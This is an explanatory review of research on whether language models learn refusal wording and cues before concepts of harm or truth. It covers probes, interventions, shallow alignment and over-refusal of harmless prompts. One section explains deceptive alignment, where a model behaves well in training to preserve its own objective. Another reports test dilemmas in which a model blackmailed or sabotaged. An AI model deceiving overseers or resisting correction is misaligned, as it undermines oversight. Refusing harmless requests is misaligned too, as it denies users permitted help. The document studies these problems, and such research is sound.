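# Do language models learn the form of aligned behaviour before its underlying concepts?

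## What it means to learn form before concept

Alignment is the training developers use to try to make a language model refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and act on stated values. This training changes what models write, but researchers disagree about what it changes inside them. A model may refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful or because the request contains words usually found in harmful ones, and its reason may change during training. A model that relies on the words will refuse harmless requests that contain them and may help with harmful requests that avoid them.

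When a model declines to explain how to blow up a house, its internal state may have tracked the danger to people, or it may have responded to the phrase "blow up", which came before a refusal in its training examples. Asking how to blow up a balloon helps to separate these explanations, because the phrase is the same but the request is harmless. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) put both questions to two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. One version refused both requests and advised care when handling balloons. The other warned that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous, then gave step-by-step instructions for the balloon.

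Both versions came from the same starting model and were trained on the same 256 harmful requests, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Only the example responses to the harmful requests differed. In one set, each response opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. Kim and Kim removed the stock refusal from the other set and kept the reason. On XSTest-Safe, a collection of harmless questions in alarming language, the version trained with the stock refusal answered 39% and the version trained without it answered 71%. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, both complied 2% of the time, so testing on AdvBench alone would not have shown a difference between them. On a second harmful set, the version trained without the stock refusal complied slightly more often, at 6% compared with 2%.

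The *form* of an aligned response is what a reader can observe in it, such as the wording, the tone and the act of refusing. A *surface cue* is a feature of the input, such as "blow up" or a chat format, that usually accompanies a property but is not the property. A *concept* is an internal representation that tracks a property such as harm across changes of wording and setting. This definition leaves open whether the model understands harm as a person does. The balloon answer is weak evidence of a concept, because "balloon" is itself a cue and a model with enough cues could give the same answer. Tests that vary harm and wording independently can help show whether the model is using a concept or only cues.

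### How training produces an aligned model

Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. One adjustment is a step. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a recipe, a crime report or a quarrel about ethics, but which nobody has yet trained to answer as an assistant. That is the job of *post-training*, and developers have several methods for it:

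- In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token.
- In *preference optimisation*, it learns to favour responses marked as better over responses marked as worse. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used variant, works straight from such pairs.
- In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses and a score pushes it towards the high-scoring ones. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgements, or from a fixed rule.

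Companies combine these. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe a sequence that also includes *synthetic document training*, in which the model reads generated articles and stories about how it should behave.

In all of these methods, the training signal depends on the model's output. If every harmful request in the examples also contains an alarming word, then a model that relies on the word and a model that relies on the harm will produce the same responses and receive the same corrections. Training then favours one over the other only if it is easier to learn.

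To see what a model learned first, researchers need *checkpoints*, saved copies from different moments in its training. Two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, come with many of them. A pattern that represents something at one checkpoint may have changed by the next, so researchers have to refit their measurement tools or match patterns between checkpoints. The files can also be wrong. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found that a widely copied set of Pythia checkpoints had identical weights under different step labels.

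### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which can be treated as a point $h$ in a space of many dimensions. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier on these points. Researchers collect activations for, say, harmful and harmless requests, and fit weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe also works on examples it has not seen, the property is readable from the activations. The weights define a *direction* in the space. Researchers can also find a direction more simply by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's.

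A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, lists several ways this happens. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, such as alarming words when the property is harm. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from partial information. One way to check for this is to refit the probe on the same examples with random labels and measure how much more accurate it is with the real ones.

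Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, and later layers may never use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model had picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. A probe on the model's final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

Showing use takes a *causal intervention*, a change to an internal component followed by a look at the behaviour. Researchers can push the activation along a direction, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. They can delete the direction, by subtracting from $h$ its component along $w$:

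$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Researchers can also copy the component from one input into the model's processing of another, a technique called patching. If refusals rise and fall with the change, the component influences refusal. It is harder to infer from unchanged behaviour that a component has no influence. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may survive a deletion because the model holds the same information elsewhere. A push may also change behaviour through pathways that have little to do with the property under study, they note.

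Information that a probe can read from a model may have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B and split it into many small features. They then deleted features while the model judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

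Xun followed the same gap through training, in six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. From step 1,000 onwards, a probe could read the target almost perfectly in every model. Pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and in four of the other five it moved the answer the wrong way. The tasks concerned answer formats and had no moral content, Xun tested only one simple kind of push, and a repeat on OLMo-2 gave only weak support. Still, when a property becomes readable is a poor guide to when, or whether, a model begins to use it.

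### Three questions of order

"Form before concept" can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted as evidence about another.

The **readability** version of the question is whether probes can detect word-level cues in a model before they can detect concepts that depend on context. This is mostly a question about pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested it on early checkpoints of a small OLMo-2 model, using pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Where a single loaded word made the moral difference ("She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman"), probes passed 70% accuracy at step 1,000. Where the difference depended on context (lying to one's parents to *protect* a brother, or to *humiliate* him), they passed it at about step 5,000. The lag alone is weak evidence, because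 tasks that a word count can solve tend to become readable earlier on any probe. A transfer test on the finished model gives better evidence that the later signal is more than vocabulary. A probe trained on three kinds of sentence reached 85% accuracy on a fourth kind that shared almost none of the telltale words, while a word-count classifier reached 60%.

Learning form before concept can mean that a model produces aligned output before that output depends on the concept. The balloon case is an example, and the concept may have been readable in the model all along. The connection between concept and output can also be lost later. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve refusals during further fine-tuning, cites evidence that a model may go on representing harmfulness after it has begun to give harmful answers.

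**Breadth.** A model may learn to behave well in familiar situations before it behaves well in general. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues traced the original misconduct mainly to a gap in the earlier safety training, which was nearly all chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

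The answer can differ for readability, connection and breadth even within one model, and form can come first in each for an unrelated reason. A model might acquire moral vocabulary before moral context, with both in place early in pretraining, so that form came first in readability. In post-training it might then learn to refuse at the phrase "blow up" without using the concept it already has, so that form also came first in connection for a while. It might later come to depend on the concept in chat but not when it operates tools, in which case form came first in breadth too.

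### Three accounts and what they predict

On the **form-first account**, aligned behaviour depends at first on surface cues, and on the underlying concept only later, if at all. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe these cues as "refusal triggers", harmless parts of a harmful request that training ties to refusal along with the harm. For example, they turned a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into a harmless one about opening a filing cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model with its safety behaviour removed refused about 4% of such sanitised requests. After SFT on harmful requests and refusals alone, it refused all of them, which is not very surprising because that training contained only refusals. A more informative run gave ordinary helpful examples 80% of the weight, and the model still refused 71% of the sanitised requests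 and 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped details such as the cabinet. The model refused less often when requests were less similar to the training examples, though all of these requests were harmless.

Qi and colleagues found that alignment training can produce refusals largely by changing the first few tokens of the response. Researchers call this *shallow alignment*, though they also use the term for other things. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on this finding and proposes connecting the recognition of harm to the whole response.

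On the **concept-first account**, the base model already has the concept, and alignment training connects behaviour to it. The best-known related claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style of response to use with people. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of post-training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute part of the dispute to loose terms and propose a measure. They define $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches performance $\delta$ on task $T$ with access to a model whose weights are $\theta$. In these terms, the hypothesis is that this length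 is small for many difficult tasks once the model is pretrained. They found programs of 151 kilobytes that brought models to strong performance on some of their tasks.

Those tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result applies to harm only by analogy. It also doesn't settle whether refusal is linked to a rich concept of harm or to a list of alarming words, because a change as small as 151 kilobytes could create either link.

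In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a newer, related view that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a good character's values would come largely from pretraining. Anthropic, on its *persona selection model* page summarizing the work, is less sure that the idea is a complete explanation or that it will hold for models with much longer post-training.

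On the **data-dependent account**, neither order is fixed, and the training examples determine whether behaviour attaches to a cue or to a concept. Kim and Kim's two models are the simplest illustration. For each of five keywords, they also trained a model with the stock refusal added only to responses whose request contained that word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while the models trained on the other four words stayed at 88% or 90% on the same questions. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance with harmless money questions fell in all five models. There were only 50 questions per word, so each difference reflects a handful of answers, but the same base model acquired different cues depending on where the refusal appeared in the training data.

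The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Probes | Interventions | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form-first | When refusals first appear, cues are readable; the concept is missing or has no link to refusal | Changing cue features shifts refusals; changing the harm direction does little | Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) where wording is alarming; compliance where harm comes in mild or unfamiliar wording |
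| Concept-first | A harm probe that survives rewording already works on the base model | The base model's harm direction controls refusals after alignment | A little alignment training carries over to new wording; where refusals fail, harm often stays readable |
| Data-dependent | Models with different post-training may look alike to a probe | Which direction controls refusals varies with the training examples | Changing the examples changes how far good behaviour carries, with the base model held fixed |

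Some of these observations fit both accounts. The concept-first account predicts that a harm probe will work on a base model, but the form-first account can also be true if refusals do not yet depend on what the probe found. Over-refusal may come from a cue, or from a real but imprecise representation of harm in which blowing up a balloon is too close to blowing up a house. Interventions provide the most direct evidence because they test what refusals depend on, and they are most informative when researchers repeat them at several checkpoints or on models with different training examples.

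## What theory and small models say about the order of learning

Researchers can choose every training example for a small model and save copies of the model as often as they like, which is rarely practical with a large one. In most experiments on small models, the models learn frequent, simple patterns first. It is less clear whether they learn concepts late. One small language model learned the concept of truth late, but an image model could manipulate a concept some time before its ordinary output showed this.

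### Why frequent patterns come early

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works out for each example how the weights should change to reduce the error on it, and then moves the weights by the average over a batch of $n$ examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The weights are $\theta$, the error on example $i$ is $\ell_i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In this average, gradients that point the same way add up, and those that point in different directions mostly cancel. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) attributes the early learning of simple patterns to this effect, since many examples push the weights towards them at once, while complex patterns lack this agreement and are learned later or never. Refusal training can have the same imbalance. If every example response opens with the same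 apology and then gives its own reason, every example pushes the model towards the apology, but only a few push it towards any one reason.

The order of learning can be derived exactly for two-layer linear networks, which only multiply their input by two weight matrices. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that a network starting from very small weights learns the components of its data one by one, strongest first. Learning time is inversely proportional to a component's strength, so a component ten times as strong takes a tenth of the time to learn. Each layer's weight grows at a rate proportional to the other's, so progress is almost invisible while both are near zero and then becomes rapid. The loss therefore falls in steps, with plateaus between them. Proofs of this pattern cover linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*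 (2025) lists deeper networks as an open problem.

The order also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the newer optimiser Muon, learns all components at the same speed. Weaker components need less change, so it finishes learning them first.

Word frequencies are very uneven. By Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word appears roughly in proportion to $1/k$, so a few words make up much of any text and many others hardly appear. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) shows that plain gradient descent performs poorly on such data, even when a model only has to predict each word from the one before. It cites evidence that Adam, a widely used optimiser, performs better. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examined when individual tokens were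 learned and found that rare ones were still learned much later than common ones, although the overall loss curve was smooth.

Language models also learn simple token statistics before more complex ones. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, generated text that reproduced only the single-token frequencies of the Pythia models' training data, or only its token-pair frequencies, and measured how well successive checkpoints predicted it. The models learned single-token frequencies first and pair frequencies next. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) found that models learned interactions among more tokens later still. An alarming word is a single-token pattern, so models are likely to learn it early. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's result that loaded words became readable in OLMo-2 before moral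 context did.

An early pattern may also block a later one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly, but the networks relied only on the simple one. Scrambling the complex features left accuracy perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. These were synthetic and image tasks, and the complex features added no predictive information. But if some training examples contradict the simple feature, a network that relies on it keeps making errors, and those errors keep changing its weights.

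The surface pattern is also not necessarily the simpler one. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained models on tasks such as turning statements into questions. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause, and the two rules give the same result on many sentences. Earlier researchers had argued that transformers, the type of network behind language models, favour the main-clause rule because it is simpler. *Sometimes I am a Tree* instead attributes the preference to the training data, which could lead a model to either rule. This supports the data-dependent account, at least for grammar.

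### Memorised facts and a direction for truth

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks could fit all their training examples long before they got held-out examples right. They called this *grokking*. Most later research used arithmetic and similar tasks, with many passes over the same data. Some of it found that the networks' internals began to change before their test results did.

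*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable delay for truth. Each training sequence has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. No token marks a sequence as false, so a model can detect a false sequence only by comparing $y$ with what it has already learned about $x$.

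The design assumes that false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in news articles where annotators had labelled how certain it was that each event had happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled as certain not to have happened about twice as often as chance would predict.

If falsehoods cluster, a model that recognises the first statement as false can predict the second attribute better. Let $T$ record whether a sequence is true, and let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of attributes. A model that has memorised every fact but ignores $T$ does best by giving the memorised answer $g(x')$ this probability:

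$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

It gives every other attribute $(1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$. A model that infers $T$ has no loss on true sequences and a loss of $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits on random ones. As the number of attributes grows, the gap between the two average losses approaches the binary entropy of $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T}-\mathcal{L}_{T}\;\to\; H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

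At $\rho = 0.5$ both terms equal 0.5, so inferring truth saves 1 bit per sequence, the most it can save. At $\rho = 0.99$ the terms are about 0.014 and 0.066, so it saves about 0.08 bits.

The main experiment used $\rho = 0.99$ and 512 attributes. Guessing among 512 attributes gives a loss of 9 bits. Memorising the facts reduces this by about 8.8 bits on average, and inferring truth reduces it by a further 0.08. The pressure to memorise is thus roughly a hundred times as strong, so by the reasoning above about strong and weak components, memorisation should come first.

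A one-layer model put almost all its probability on the memorised answer within 1,000 batches, whether or not the first statement was true. A linear probe for truth abruptly began to work at about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million training examples. Around then, the model also became less confident in the memorised answer when the first statement was false. Truth therefore became readable by the probe and began to affect predictions at about the same time, unlike the answer formats that Xun tracked in Pythia.

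The mechanism explains why memory has to come first. In a simplified version of the model, attention averages contributions from $x$ and $y$, and training gives the weight matrix $W$ this structure:

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here $e$ is a token's input vector, $u$ is its output vector, and the coefficients are positive. "The capital city of France" contributes a positive "Paris" term and a negative copy of itself. The token "Paris" contributes the same terms with the signs reversed. After a true statement, these contributions largely cancel and leave a short activation vector. If the second token is "Rome", the contributions don't cancel because they concern different countries, so the vector is longer.

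A normalisation step then divides the vector by its length. This enlarges whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction about $x'$, so the model is more confident after a true statement. The same rescaling lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, the simplified model has no linear separation at the position of $y$.

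This supports the form-first account less than it may seem to. The truth signal compares statements with the memorised facts, so those facts are not surface cues for truth. The model learns the concept late, which fits the account, but it has nothing like an alarming word that stands in for truth until then.

The training data also affected when the truth direction appeared. Raising $\rho$ to 0.999, which cuts the saving to about 0.01 bits, delayed it but did not prevent it. A model with trainable attention never developed a truth direction when the data contained no false sequences. Small transformers trained on pairs of written statements, such as claims about where people worked, also learned facts before truth. They memorised at similar speeds and differed mainly in when they started to become less confident after false statements.

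The two phases overlap in a larger model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on statements that came after either true or false statements. In the table, AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next word.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC for truth | Extra entropy after false context |
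|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

All three measures rise together for most of training. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because a real model keeps encountering new facts. Barez and colleagues similarly describe fact learning as a long plateau shaped by how often different entities appear in the data, so a model can be comparing statements about well-known places while still memorising obscure ones. In Pythia, the truth signal also grew gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation created it. The small model shows one way truth could become readable, but Pythia seems to work differently.

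### Familiar phrases before grammatical rules

Grokking is hard to look for in pretraining because the model doesn't see a fixed training set repeatedly. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, addressed this by searching the pretraining text for phrases from their test, BLiMP. BLiMP pairs each grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, the researchers extracted the shortest phrase that contained the contrast (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") and checked whether either version occurred in the pretraining text.

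They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. The lag is the difference between the first checkpoints at which accuracy reached 80% on unseen and on seen phrases:

$$\Delta t = t_{\text{unseen}}(80\%) - t_{\text{seen}}(80\%)$$

For five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on seen phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on unseen ones, across three training runs. Randomly splitting the same examples into groups of the same sizes seldom produced lags as long. The model's average preference for the grammatical sentence, measured on a continuous scale, mostly rose over the same period, so the change is not just a product of the 80% threshold.

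The model's internals also changed during training. For "this sketch", one attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) at first linked "sketch" mainly to "Raymond", the opening word, and later mainly to "this", the word that determines the grammar. How well a direction in the model's internals separated good sentences from bad ones did not always match the model's accuracy. A direction for irregular past participles separated them early in training, well before accuracy on unseen phrases reached 80%. For one kind of subject–verb agreement, the direction stayed close to chance even as the model became accurate.

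The selection of phenomena limits how far the result generalises. The researchers kept only six of BLiMP's 67 datasets, excluding those that the model learned too quickly, never learned well, or that did not suit the phrase method. One of the six showed no lag in any run, and they left it out of the main analysis. The order is therefore common among rules that a small model learns at a moderate pace, but it is unknown whether it holds for most other rules.

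Word frequency may also explain part of the lag. Phrases that occur in ordinary web text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and models learn common words earlier. The random splits matched the groups' sizes but not their word frequencies. The rule behind the "unseen" phrases was also not new, since the model had already seen other phrases that followed it.

Even if a model clearly succeeded at some tests before others, that order would not show what it had learned. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) simulated verb learners that stored only individual examples, and some of them appeared to learn an abstraction first. When a learner has seen a verb only a few times, its estimate for that verb stays close to a general background pattern, which can look like a rule. Muckatira and colleagues found the opposite order, but the same caution applies. Their attention results are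 better evidence of a rule than their accuracy curves.

### A concept that ordinary prompts do not reach

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied a small diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise, guided by a description. They trained it on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked for a small blue circle. That combination was not in the training data, so the model had to vary size and colour independently to draw it.

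It learned colour sooner when the red and blue contrasted more strongly, and size sooner when the circles differed more in size. Park and colleagues call this sensitivity the *concept signal*. If $z_i$ is the value of a concept and $\mathcal{G}$ turns concept values into an image, the signal is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Early in training, when asked for a small blue circle, the model produced an image close to one of its training classes, with the stronger concept right and the weaker one wrong. Someone who saw only the images would conclude that the model had memorised those classes and had not yet separated colour from size.

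Park and colleagues then tried two other ways of eliciting small blue circles at each checkpoint. One added a component for "blue" to the model's activations. The other exaggerated the colour in the description, for instance by changing its RGB values from $(0.4, 0.4, 0.6)$ to $(0.3, 0.3, 0.7)$. Both methods worked from about step 6,000 in all five training runs. Ordinary descriptions worked from about step 8,000 in some runs and never in the others. The interventions failed before step 6,000, so they could not have created the ability by themselves.

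The researchers also took the description-reading module from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary descriptions then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. The last thing the model learned was mostly how to connect the description to a concept it could already manipulate.

This reverses the order suggested by the images. The concept appeared in ordinary output at step 8,000 or never, but interventions revealed it by step 6,000, when only its connection to the prompt was missing. The form-first account is still right about the connection, because the output depended for a while on resemblance to familiar classes, but it would be wrong about whether the model had the concept. If refusals develop similarly, a language model that refuses harmless questions about shooting may already distinguish harmful from harmless shooting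 internally.

The gap also appeared with photographs of faces. In one experiment, the model had to combine two attributes, female and wearing a hat, that it had not seen together in training. Interventions could produce the combination, but ordinary prompts never did in two million steps. In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half of the descriptions of red triangles, which led the model to associate triangles with red. Exaggerated prompts reliably produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

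### Proxies before the objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about goals. It considers a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. That objective may differ from the *base objective*, which is used to score the model in training. Suppose developers train a robot to clean floors, but it learns to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot will score well while vacuuming the floor is the easiest way to collect dust, but if it later finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil. The amount of dust collected is a *proxy*, something that correlates with the base objective in training.

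Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies to come first because gradient descent improves each part of a network given the state of the other parts. A new part brings no benefit until the parts it depends on work, so parts with few dependencies tend to develop earlier. To pursue dust, the robot needs to predict how its actions affect dust. To pursue cleanliness by controlling dust, it must also represent how dust in the vacuum cleaner relates to a clean floor, which is of little use until it can control the dust. A model might therefore become good at pursuing a proxy before it pursues the base objective, if it ever does.

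A model may learn what the base objective is without pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *internalisation*, in which training changes the model's own objective to match the base objective, from *modelling*, in which the model represents the base objective as a fact about its situation. They suggest that modelling might be faster, because a capable model could work out a lot about its training from its inputs, while internalisation depends on the small weight changes that follow each mistake. If the model also had goals that extended beyond the current training episode, and expected training to stop changing it eventually, it might behave well to keep its own objective. They call this *deceptive alignment* and describe their analysis as speculative.

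The argument is weaker for language models because of the order in which they are usually trained. The robot has to acquire its goal and its understanding of the world together. On the concept-first account, a language model has the relevant concepts before post-training begins, so connecting its behaviour to one of them might take less change than building a separate proxy. Hubinger and colleagues describe something close to this as *corrigible alignment*, in which the model's objective comes to point at its own representation of the base objective. They doubt that this is likely, partly because the model would need the representation beforehand, but pretraining may supply it.

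Much then depends on whether a model represents what its developers want before it acquires long-range goals, which is the safer order. Next-token training favours this order because it gives the model little reason to form such goals. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might give it more reason to form them. Pretraining also supplies ready-made cues, such as alarming words, and the dependency argument gives no reason to favour the concept over these cues.

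### What carries over to large models

Small experiments can show that an order of learning is possible and sometimes explain it. They are poor at predicting the order for a particular concept in a large model, partly because their designers define the concept in advance. In the truth experiment, each subject has one correct attribute, and a statement counts as "true" if it gives the attribute most often paired with that subject in training. No comparable rule defines harm. Even for truth, a model trained on a popular misconception could represent it as true, and an assistant may not state what it represents as true.

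All of these models also began with random weights, so their training was closer to pretraining than to post-training. The nearest parallel to alignment training is Park and colleagues' finding that their model learned how to use prompts late, but it was an image model with a handful of concepts.

Step counts do not transfer between models of different sizes, and the effect of size on learning speed is uncertain. On most of the grammar datasets, Muckatira and colleagues' 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on unseen phrases before their 130-million-parameter model did. They suggest that a smaller model has less room to memorise and so has to find general patterns sooner. But the larger model trained at half the learning rate, which could have slowed it.

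*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, notes that near the point where an ability emerges, models that differ only in their random starting weights can fall into distinct groups that generalise differently. One training run of a large model may therefore show an order of learning that a second run would not repeat. The best test would deliberately vary the training data at full scale. Barez and colleagues say that researchers seldom do this because of the cost, but describe one project that trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data. That project tested whether filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards, and did not examine the order of learning.

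## Probes across pretraining and the appearance of moral concepts

Alignment training starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text about right and wrong. Researchers can study what the model represents about morality, and how early, by fitting the same linear probes at successive pretraining checkpoints. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, did this with 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their probes covered truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness to typing errors. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and fluctuated thereafter. It was highest in the middle layers.

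Some of these probes may have detected only surface cues. The robustness probe just had to identify sentences in which 5% of the letters had changed case, and true and false answers can also differ in vocabulary. Researchers have since tried to rule this out.

### Loaded words before moral context

Reblitz-Richardson compared loaded words with moral context using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps (roughly 2.1 billion tokens) from step 0 to step 36,000. The checkpoints cover about 76 billion of the roughly 2.2 trillion tokens the finished model was trained on, or only the first 3.5% of its training.

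The loaded-word set had 240 sentence pairs and the context set had 200. In one context pair, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a *hungry* stranger or a *wealthy* one. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free an *innocent* prisoner or a *guilty* one. Reblitz-Richardson kept 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" and "torture", out of the context pairs and added two comparison sets on sentiment and grammar.

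The table shows when probes first averaged 70% accuracy across the model's 16 layers. Word-count accuracy is the score of a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

| What differs within a pair | Example | Word-count accuracy | Step at 70% | Tokens by then | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | betrayed / greeted | 86% | 1,000 | 2 billion | 96% |
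| Sentiment | excellent / terrible food | 80% | 2,000 | 4 billion | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | bread for a hungry / wealthy stranger | 63% | 5,000 | 11 billion | 77% |
| Grammar | handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 59% | 6,000 | 13 billion | 77% |

Moral meaning in context thus became readable about 8 billion tokens after loaded words did. But the rows are also in order of word-count accuracy, so the onsets may only reflect how easily the pairs in each dataset can be told apart by vocabulary alone. The figure of 5,000 steps is also imprecise, since four random splits of the pairs into training and test sets gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps.

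The lower ceiling for context may mean that a model this small represents moral context poorly, or that the probe is too crude to detect it, because averaging the activations over all the words in a sentence loses most of the information about their order. Running the same probes on larger models would help decide between these explanations, but Reblitz-Richardson has not yet done this for the context pairs.

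Reblitz-Richardson describes loaded words as arriving in a step and context as arriving gradually, and compares this with the sudden changes in grokking. A step-like arrival would be a *phase transition*, a change concentrated in a short stretch of training. Average accuracy on loaded words seems to have risen a little more slowly than that, from 59% before training to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000.

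### Testing the probe on unfamiliar words

Reblitz-Richardson's transfer test gives better evidence. The context pairs fall into four groups, according to whether the moral difference lies in the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. On the finished model, probes trained on three groups averaged 84.8% on the fourth, compared with 59.8% for a word count. The roles group, which includes the judge and the prisoner, is the hardest for a word count, but the probe trained on the other three groups still reached 81% on it.

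At step 0, this transfer accuracy was 55%, close to chance. It rose to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, and stayed near that level until step 36,000. The probe was more accurate than the word count by step 2,000, only one checkpoint after loaded words passed 70%. Most of the increase came after that, so vocabulary still seems to have come first, but by a smaller margin than the onsets suggest.

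The word count is a weak baseline, though, because it treats "safe" and "protect" as unrelated, whereas a language model's vectors for words of similar tone tend to lie close together. A probe could learn from "protect" and "humiliate" that pleasant words mark the moral side, and apply this to "safe" and "hurt". Some pairs are hard to explain this way. "Hungry" is no more pleasant than "wealthy", yet the probe reached at least 80% on that group, as it did on every other. Even so, a classifier that averaged ordinary word vectors would have been a fairer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson also left paraphrases for later work, and a representation of a concept should hold when the wording changes.

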